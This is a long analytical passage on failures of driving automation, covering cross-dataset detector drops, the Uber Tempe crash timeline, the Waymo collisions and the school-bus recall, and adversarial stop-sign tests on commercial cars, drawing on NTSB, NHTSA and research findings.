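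Test organisations around the world use mannequins built to a common specification, and Kidd and Spivey also suggest that manufacturers may tune their systems to it. A system tuned that way could pass the test by relying on features that many real pedestrians lack.

The benefits of automatic braking also depend on light. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) notes that the systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but the earlier research behind that figure found no benefit on unlit roads at night. The average hides this failure, which matters because nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen in the dark.

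### Detectors on unfamiliar datasets

A detector's score on its own dataset is also an average over the places and cameras in that dataset, and it can drop on another dataset, as the Cityscapes detector's did on KITTI. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) measured this drop for the YOLOv7 detector. When trained only on KITTI, it had a mean average precision of 11.1% on BDD100K, 56.2 points below the result without a change of dataset. The drop was much smaller for a model trained only on BDD100K, which reached 64.1% on KITTI.

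These drops are probably larger than a developer would see in practice. The researchers started each network from random parameters to compare the datasets fairly, whereas most developers start from a network already trained on a large general dataset. BDD100K includes night scenes and a wider range of weather than KITTI, which was recorded by day around one German city. That would explain why the transfer works better in one direction, though the experiment did not isolate the effect of these differences.

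Training on more images does not necessarily help. *Descriptor* (2026), a dataset paper, compared collections of street images in colour and infrared, using the same small detector to find people. One collection, LLVIP, is far larger than most of the others, but models trained on it did poorly on the rest. A model trained on several collections together did best on each of them. The paper describes these results as preliminary, but they fit the argument about exceptions in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that adding more images of the same kind does little to stop a network from relying on a shortcut.

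*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) warns that cross-dataset tests mix real differences in appearance with artefacts of the evaluation. For example, if one dataset labels a cyclist as a "person" and another uses a separate class for riders, a detector can lose points for a correct detection. A lower score may come from differences in labelling, lighting, cameras, object sizes or surroundings, and the cause of any particular drop is usually unknown. Cross-dataset scores are also totals, so they show that a detector misses more people in a new place but not which people it misses.

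### Groups without labels

Calculating a detector's recall for wheelchair users requires images in which they are labeled. Li and colleagues added their own labels for age and gender because most driving datasets had none, and they list disability among the attributes that still need labels. Their results therefore don't show how often detectors miss a person who is in a wheelchair, on crutches or bending down to pick something up.

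Labels alone would not show whether detectors miss wheelchair users more often. Suppose, for illustration, that one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair. A collection the size of theirs would then contain about 20. A detector that found all 20 could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 wheelchair users, all of them detected. Seeking them out would be quicker than recording more ordinary traffic. For now, any gap for this group could come from scarce data, the lower height of a seated person or something else.

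### The Santa Monica collision

A child who suddenly appears mid-block seems like someone a detector would miss. On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, an unoccupied Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and a school security camera. Waymo published its own account in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026).

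| | NTSB | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Where the girl came from | She got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed in front of it, behind a large SUV | From behind a tall SUV, directly into the car's path |
| Speed before braking | 17 mph | About 17 mph |
| When the car detected her | Not stated | Immediately, as she began to emerge |
| Speed at impact | Not stated | Under 6 mph |
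| Comparison with a human driver | None | An attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, by Waymo's own model |

The two accounts agree where they overlap, including that the car braked before it hit the girl. Only Waymo reports that the car detected her immediately, which is the most important claim here. If that is right, the scene was rare but perception did not fail, because the sensors had no view of the girl until she came out from between the vehicles, and by then the car was too close to stop.

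That moves the question from detection to speed. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens the US vehicle safety regulator's investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The speed limit where the car hit the child was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

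By Waymo's figures, a car travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 mph would have stopped before reaching the pedestrian if it had braked equally hard from the same point. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225.

The same calculation can be applied to Waymo's comparison with a human driver. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 14² = 93, a little over a third of the distance the car used. If both brake hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the human driver reacts about 0.3 seconds later than the car did, which is a believable difference. But the comparison puts the human driver in the same situation, presumably at the same 17 mph, and a careful parent passing a line of cars outside a school might have been driving more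 slowly.

It was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Even if Waymo's account of the detection is correct, it describes a single encounter, in daylight and dry weather. By the formula behind the rule of three, one successful detection rules out only miss rates above 95%.

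## What went wrong when Uber's test car met a pedestrian away from a crosswalk?

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Uber's test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lights. Nothing stood between her and the car for at least 5.6 seconds before the crash, whereas the girl in Santa Monica came out from behind an SUV when the Waymo car was already too close to stop. The Uber car's radar and lidar had both detected Herzberg early enough for ordinary braking to prevent the collision.

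### From first detection to impact

Uber gave the investigators its logs, so the record of those seconds is unusually detailed. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was traveling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, and Herzberg was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Path it predicted for her |
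|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
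| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had lost a little speed by the time of impact, mostly because it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

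The software detected an object at Herzberg's position almost the whole time but never labeled it a pedestrian. A benchmark that scores each class separately would therefore count her as a false negative every time.

### Losing the track

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it stopped using those positions whenever the object's class changed. It then had no record of movement, so when it classified the pedestrian as a vehicle 4.2 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would stay where she was.

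Keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had stayed the same just long enough for the software to use a short track. Both times it predicted that Herzberg would travel up the left lane with the traffic, although she was walking across it. The software assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of following their lane, and it apparently gave that goal more weight than a few tenths of a second of sideways movement.

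No label would have made the software start from the assumption that Herzberg was crossing the road. "Vehicle" and "bicycle" implied movement along the lane, and "other" implied no movement. For a "pedestrian" away from a crosswalk, the software relied only on measured movement, and it erased that record each time the label changed.

### What a straight line would have predicted

The NTSB's measurements are good enough to estimate what the software would have predicted if it had ignored the labels and extended Herzberg's track in a straight line. The northbound road was 51 feet wide at the crash site. Counting from the median kerb, the turn lanes took up about the first 20 feet, the left through lane ran from 20 to 33 feet, and the car's lane ran from 33 to 47 feet.

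Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median kerb at first detection. If the car hit her near the middle of its lane, at 40 feet, she covered 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, or about 5.4 feet per second. With t as the time in seconds since first detection, her distance from the kerb was roughly

y(t) = 10 + 5.4t

This fits the other observations. It puts her at 19 feet when 3.9 seconds remained, and the NTSB has her just entering the left through lane then. It puts her at 32 feet when 1.5 seconds remained, when the software registered an object partly in the car's lane. (The front wheel of the bicycle was ahead of her.)

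That speed, 5.4 feet per second, is calculated using the point of impact. A live system would not have had that information and would have had to estimate the pedestrian's speed from her earlier positions. By 4.2 seconds before impact, lidar had tracked her for a full second. If each position was off by up to half a foot, the estimated speed would be off by at most 1 foot per second, giving a range of 4.4 to 6.4 feet per second. At any speed in that range, she would be in the car's lane when the car arrived.

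The car was then about 263 feet away. It could have stopped in that distance by braking steadily at about 2.5 metres per second squared, roughly a third of the limit above which Uber's software classified a situation as an emergency. Even 2.6 seconds before impact, when the label changed to "bicycle", braking at about 4 metres per second squared would have been enough.

Herzberg was already in the road and moving at a steady pace, so assuming she would continue in a straight line would have correctly predicted her path about three seconds before the software detected the emergency. That assumption fails for people who walk towards a kerb and stop, and a car that braked for all of them would be uncomfortable to ride in.

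### One second without braking

Uber used the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", to guard against false alarms. After the delay, if the car could still avoid the collision within its braking limits, it would brake as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it would only slow gradually and sound an alert. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

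Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the emergency began. The table gives rough estimates of how fast the car would have been going at the point of impact if it had braked immediately. These estimates don't include the gentle slowing already under way.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
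| Up to 7 m/s², building at Uber's limit of 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| 0.92 g, the most the car could manage on that road, at full force instantly | Stops about 5 feet short |

No brakes reach full force instantly, and with a delay of two-tenths of a second, the last figure would become an impact at about 14 mph, but the difference between the rows would still be large. Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped very little, because the limit on how quickly braking could build up left the car almost no room to slow down. The rule against braking only to reduce the severity of a collision would also still have applied.

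The car's factory-installed automatic braking system, made by Volvo, had no such rule. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's speed and angle. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of the variations, in many cases because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. But in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

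### Did the classifier learn to rely on crosswalks?

People often cite the crash as an example of a network that had learned to recognise pedestrians only at crosswalks. One sentence in the NTSB's account seems to support this. In it, the NTSB wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path because there was no crosswalk where she was crossing, and that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Fortune (2019) quoted nearly the same words from the documents released before the final report.

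IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* states that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. The web page *Short Summary #1* asserts that the training data contained pedestrians only on crosswalks. The first claim could describe a written rule, while the second describes a shortcut the network learned from its examples.

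A written rule against labeling anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. Uber's software had a procedure for predicting the path of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, which would have been pointless if nobody there could receive that label. The NTSB writes in its analysis that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. It attributes the failure to classify Herzberg to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

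The disputed sentence probably conflates two failures, a missing goal and a wrong label. An earlier version, in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, refers to her *goal* "as a jaywalking pedestrian or a cyclist", where the final version refers to her path. A rule about crosswalks directly explains the missing goal but not the wrong label, which the software chose first.

Uber's classifier could have chosen the wrong label because it had learned to associate pedestrians with crosswalks. If nearly all the pedestrians in its training data were at crosswalks, it could have come to rely on the crosswalks, as any network trained on such data could. But the NTSB doesn't describe the training data or what the classifier used to tell a pedestrian from a bicycle, and *Short Summary #1* can't replace that evidence.

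There are other plausible explanations. Herzberg was about 100 metres away when lidar first registered her, close to the limit of its stated range, so the lidar probably returned few points from her. In the forward camera's recording, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. She was also walking beside a bicycle, so the label "bicycle" was at least partly right, and from the side their combined outline resembles neither an ordinary pedestrian nor a cyclist.

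Uber later ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data recorded in the crash and told investigators that this version correctly classified Herzberg at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact. If so, the sensors had captured enough to identify her as a pedestrian on a stretch of road without a crosswalk. But the new version contained many changes, and Uber did not report which one made the difference. It would have been more informative to run the March software on the same data with a crosswalk added to the scene and the map. If the label had then changed to "pedestrian", the crosswalk would have been the cause, though the test would still not show whether the software had learned the association from data or engineers had written it into the code.

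According to the record, Uber's system was designed on the assumption that pedestrians away from a crosswalk did not need to be assigned the goal of crossing the street. The record does not establish whether the classifier had learned anything similar.

### A model that did learn from crosswalks

Engineers can remove a written goal rule once they notice it, but a model that learns to predict crossings from data may acquire a similar rule without anyone writing it. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (Yao, Atkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to estimate whether a person in a dashboard video intends to cross. The basic version received a patch of the image around the person and the position of their bounding box over time. It predicted the person's next actions, such as waiting or walking towards the road, and used those predictions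 to estimate intention.

The researchers then added information about other things in the scene, one type at a time. They tested the models on PIE, a set of street videos with 1,842 labelled pedestrians. In the table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who intends to cross gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. The last column is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

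| Scene information added | AUC | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Crosswalks | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Traffic lights | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Bus and train stops | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Traffic signs | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| The car's own motion | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Other road users | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| All six | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Only crosswalks and traffic lights helped on their own, and crosswalks alone gave the same AUC as all six together. Accuracy would not have shown this, because about 82% of the test cases involved someone who intended to cross. A program that always answered "will cross" would be right 82% of the time, as often as the full model.

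In one of the paper's examples, adding scene information made the prediction worse. Two people are waiting to cross a street that has no crosswalk, light or sign. The crossing score for one of them fell from 0.80 without scene information to 0.31 in the full model. For a person waiting at an intersection with a crosswalk, scene information raised the score from 0.75 to 0.95. Yao and colleagues comment that the full model sometimes fails to determine when to rely on the scene and when to rely on the person.

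They picked that example to illustrate a failure and give no overall score for people away from crosswalks, so it's unclear how common the problem is. Unlike Uber's classifier, the model starts with someone already labelled as a pedestrian. It is closest to Uber's goal rule and had much the same effect in this example. For a person already walking across the road, as Herzberg was, measured movement is better evidence of where they are going than any estimate of intention.

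### The probable cause

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She failed to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her last long glance began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it.

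An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped in time. That limit seems cautious. It leaves 2.1 seconds before impact, which is how long the car needed to stop from 44 mph. But the car would still have been around 130 feet from the pedestrian and needed only about 70 feet to stop, so the operator could have braked almost a second later and still stopped short.

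Visual Expert, a human-factors site, calls the NTSB's choice of probable cause surprising, because the NTSB itself accepts that people are very poor at monitoring automation. This is a strong objection, because if inattention is a normal result of the job, a safety plan that depends on attention has a predictable weakness. Uber also had direct evidence of the problem. It caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, although it rarely checked the videos from inside its cars. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would have had time to act is also sound, and it does not conflict with the objection.

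The agency found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against their complacency. It traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The agency also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

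The crosswalk assumption was a problem of risk assessment. A pedestrian crossing midblock was an edge case for the software only because its designers had left it out. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians. The company trained operators for such encounters with motorised dummies on a closed course. The median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

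### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when it relabeled the object, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking even when it would only reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. It also moved its own radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's automatic braking on as a backup. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

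When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the system also predicted that Herzberg would cross into the car's path, and it began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That agrees with the straight-line estimate, which used only her movement. But Uber ran the simulation itself, and it tested the new software on a crash its engineers already knew in detail.

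Uber also reported that removing the delay had caused no increase in false alarms. But its cars were then driving at 25 mph or less, where a car that brakes late needs far less distance to stop. The result therefore doesn't show whether the same settings would have been tolerable at the 45 mph the company had allowed in Tempe.

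## When do systems misread stop signs, on posts and on school buses?

A car can drive past a real stop sign because a branch covers it, someone has altered it, or it stands in an unusual place. It can also stop for one that doesn't control traffic, such as a picture on a billboard, a van or a shirt. Missing a real sign can cause a collision at the junction, and stopping for a picture can cause a rear-end collision because the driver behind doesn't expect a car to stop on a clear road.

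Reducing false detections of stop signs tends to increase missed ones. A detector trained to associate stop signs with posts at junctions will reject more pictures of signs, but it may also miss the real one on the side of a school bus.

Checking a sign's size involves the same trade-off. A standard American stop sign is about 75 centimetres wide, and one on a billboard might be three metres wide. In a single camera image, the standard sign at 43 metres looks as large as the billboard's at 172 metres. A car with lidar can measure the distance and calculate the sign's true size, but a car with only cameras has to estimate the distance, for instance from how fast the octagon grows as the car approaches. The octagon on a stop arm is only about 45 centimetres wide, so a filter that accepts only standard-sized signs would reject it along with the billboard and the shirt.

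### What a map adds

Some self-driving cars carry a prerecorded map that includes signs, as Uber's did in Tempe. The map helps most when something hides a sign. Suppose the map's entries are right 99 times in 100, so the odds that a mapped stop sign is there are 99 to 1. If a branch covers so much of the sign that the camera's view is ten times as likely with no sign there as with one, the odds fall to 99 × 1/10, or about 10 to 1, and the car should still stop.

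If workers have since removed the sign, the same map entry can make the car stop unnecessarily, so camera evidence has to be able to outweigh the map. A clear view of an empty corner might be 1,000 times as likely if the sign is gone as if it is still there, which would lower the odds that it is still there to about 1 to 10.

A car can also use its map to reject pictures of signs, by ignoring any octagon where the map shows no stop sign. But it would then also ignore real signs that aren't on the map, such as a newly installed sign, a portable sign at a broken traffic light, or a sign in a road worker's hand or on a school bus's stop arm. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 octagons away from mapped signs, of which 900 are pictures and 100 are real. A car that ignores them all avoids 900 needless stops but drives past 100 real signs. That makes sense only if driving past a real sign is less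 than nine times as bad as stopping for a picture, and that claim would be hard to defend.

A better rule would treat an octagon among traffic cones differently from one on a shop wall. But the system would then have to recognise roadworks and school buses reliably, which requires enough examples of each.

In 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue driving at speed, according to NHTSA. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed an update to detect and avoid such zones. The recall notice doesn't list the map as a cause, though a stored map might well lack a closure that began the night before. It is also unclear from the notice whether the cars failed to detect the signs and barriers or detected them and drove on.

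An earlier NHTSA investigation has the same limitation, because its reports don't establish that any car missed a stop sign. The agency examined reports of Waymo cars hitting gates, chains and parked vehicles, and of cars that appeared to disobey traffic control devices, a term that covers signals, road markings and cones as well as signs. It had 22 reports when it opened the case in May 2024, 17 of them about collisions. It closed the case 14 months later without further action, citing two Waymo recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

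### Altered signs and commercial cars

Controlled tests give clearer evidence because the researchers know which sign was there. Security researchers cause both mistakes on purpose. In a hiding attack, stickers on a real sign stop a detector from reporting it. In an appearing attack, a printed poster makes a detector report a sign that isn't there.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie et al., 2024) lists six earlier works that used printed material, outdoors or in other physical settings, to make detectors miss real signs, report false ones, or both. Four of them produced false signs. The patterns were designed to fool a detector, so the results show that a flat print can pass for a sign, but not how often an ordinary advertisement or shirt would.

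Only two of the six works had tried their patterns on a commercial car, and each tested only one car model. Wang and colleagues therefore tested hiding attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, but they named five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the four cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, including one that could recognise both.

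The researchers reproduced three published attacks and built each against two public detection models. They had no access to the cars' software, so the test measured whether a pattern that fools a known model also fools an unknown one. They drove each car towards the sign three times for each combination of attack and model, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

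| Function tested | Attack combinations | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 |
| Car 2, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| Car 3, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| Car 4, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| All | 30 | 2 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on models that had not been used to design those attacks. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, but only on one car's stop-sign function. Published success rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, had no effect on any of the four cars, while one successful combination used an attack with a published rate of only 18.9%.

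These results suggest that commercial systems are harder to fool than research models, but the test was small. If an attack fails three times out of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The low speed probably also made the signs easier to recognise. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, while at 35 mph it takes about three. The slower car captures seven times as many frames, and it needs to recognise the sign in only some of them.

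Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That looks too high, because they count the sales of all five candidate brands although they tested only four, and they assume that one model represents everything a brand sells. If the untested car was the Toyota, the other four brands account for only about 19%.

### Remembering a sign until the car has passed it

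Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory of signs may be a major reason why the attacks failed. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the spot. In every trial, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign was still there. The fourth, which recognised only stop signs, never did.

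Ordinary tracking usually keeps a detection for at most three seconds. These cars instead stored the sign with its location and kept it until they had passed that location. They displayed a speed limit sign only once they were passing it, when the new limit begins to apply.

With a memory like this, one missed frame hardly matters. Suppose that a car has n separate chances to recognise a sign on the way to a junction, and that its detector is wrong with probability p each time. If the errors are independent, then

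Chance of missing a real sign = pⁿ

Chance of reporting a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The car misses a real sign only if the detector fails every time, but one false detection is enough for the car to register a sign that isn't there. The table gives the results when the detector has ten chances.

| Chance of an error each time | Misses a real sign | Reports a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Practically never | 10% |
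| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Practically always |

Earlier studies usually reported an attack's average success per frame, which can be very misleading for cars with such a memory. In one of Wang and colleagues' illustrations, a hiding attack and an appearing attack each work in half of the frames, but against the whole system the hiding attack never succeeds and the appearing attack always does. When they rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for memory, the apparent success rates of some fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew everything about the model.

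The independence assumption is optimistic for real signs, though, because a branch that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next, and a detector that fails to recognise a sign in an odd place may keep missing it all the way to the junction. Memory can't help if the system never detects the sign. It helps when detections flicker on and off, which is common in moving video, but it also makes false detections last longer.

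The parking test also suggests that the cars' displays didn't need a map to confirm what the camera detected. The cars accepted a sign that the researchers put up for a second on the roof of a car park, where a map would be unlikely to list one. Accepting signs without a map is right for temporary signs, but it would also let a convincing picture of a sign fool the cars.

### Why a school bus is different

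Drivers at a stop sign on a post stop and then go when the way is clear, but for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, they have to stop and stay stopped. All 50 states legally require drivers to stop for such a bus, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

A car can therefore recognise a school bus's stop sign correctly and still break the law by following the rule for a stop sign on a post. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the school district in Austin, Texas, described something similar in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. He said that Waymo's cars treated the bus like a stop sign, and that some didn't stop at all.

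A car can't rely on a remembered location for a school bus's stop arm, because the arm folds away while the car waits and then leaves with the bus. The car has to keep checking whether the bus's signals are still active. A single frame may capture the flashing lights while they are dark, so the system needs several frames to tell whether they are flashing or switched off.

### From the Atlanta video to the recall

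The school-bus investigation began with a video from Atlanta. In September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove across the front of the bus and turned left around it. On the way, it passed the crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper, and came close to children who were getting off. It then passed the stop arm on the bus's left side.

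NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. It concluded, partly from the fleet's high mileage, that similar incidents had probably happened before.

In ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where it couldn't see the flashing lights or the stop sign, and that it had driven slowly and kept a safe distance from the children. This explanation is plausible for the start of the manoeuvre, because the stop arm is on the left of the bus and the car came from the right. It is less convincing for the rest, because the car drove across the front of the bus, where school buses also have red lights. The crossing arm and the children getting off were further signs that the bus was unloading.

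Waymo had meanwhile found a different problem, which it described on 10 December in the recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

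On this account, the car detected the bus and began to yield, and the error came later, in prediction and planning. This is also an example of an update that broke something the previous version could do, although, as far as Waymo reports, the fault was not in what the detector had learned.

On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next regular update. The fix, installed in stages between 5 and 17 November, stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. All 3,067 affected vehicles already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall in December. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

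The explanation probably doesn't cover every incident. Waymo dates the first known event from this cause to 22 September, but *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Atlanta school district's count of violations goes back to May. The filing mentions an increased rate of such events in October, which suggests that some happened earlier. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, so at least eight of Austin's were not on Waymo's list. Those eight or more may have had another cause, or Waymo may not have traced their cause yet.

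### Violations after the fix

Austin's school district could spot the violations because all 519 of its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. A contractor filters the footage, and the district's police decide whether to issue a citation. On 5 November, Waymo reported that its updates were in place. On 20 November, the district wrote to the company that five violations had occurred since that report. It demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

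Those five violations are weak evidence that the fix failed. Waymo didn't finish the update until 17 November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), so some of the cars may still have had the old software.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at those times and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service, according to the district. On 3 December, the agency sent a much longer list of questions (NHTSA, 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*). It asked how the cars detect and classify stopped school buses, what part remote workers play and how the software reached its decision in each incident. It also asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

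In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours collecting data. In a later statement to FOX 7 Austin, the company described this as a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

The exercise suggests that Waymo was at least considering whether its cars could recognise the lights on different buses. Failing to recognise them would be a perception problem, separate from the planning error in the recall. But engineers may also collect such data to rule out a cause, and Waymo hasn't published what it found. Data from seven buses in a parking lot during one visit could cover different lamps and flash patterns, but hardly the range of traffic, weather and viewing angles on the road.

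Cars with the new software kept passing school buses. Austin recorded violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing its count for the school year to 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes the 19 December video, in which a car slows but doesn't fully stop while an adult and a child cross in front of it. A local television station had counted 22 incidents by then, and children were visible in seven of them.

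Waymo maintained that its performance had improved since the update and was better than that of human drivers. Human drivers often break this law too. Of the more than 7,000 citations Austin had issued for passing school buses, only 24 went to Waymo. The district's police replied that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the autumn term didn't receive another. Neither comparison is fair. The citation totals favor Waymo because it has far fewer cars in Austin than the public does, and the repeat rate counts against it because it has far more cars than a single driver. A fair comparison would use the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

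A police citation may change how one human driver behaves, but Waymo's cars all run much the same software and keep making the same mistake until the company corrects it. The shared software should also make a correction easy to check. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the cars had thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If 3,000 of these involved a stopped bus with active signals, four weeks without a violation would give 12,000 successes, enough to show by the rule of three that the cars fail in fewer than one encounter in 4,000. The company would have to check every encounter, though, not only those that led to a citation.

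### The answer from the remote worker

The best-documented incident happened on 12 January 2026, about two months after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights strobing and two stop arms extended. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier between them.

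An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the company's remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

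CNA's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* reports that the other vehicles passing the bus prompted the car's query. The NTSB gives the order of events but doesn't say that one caused the other.

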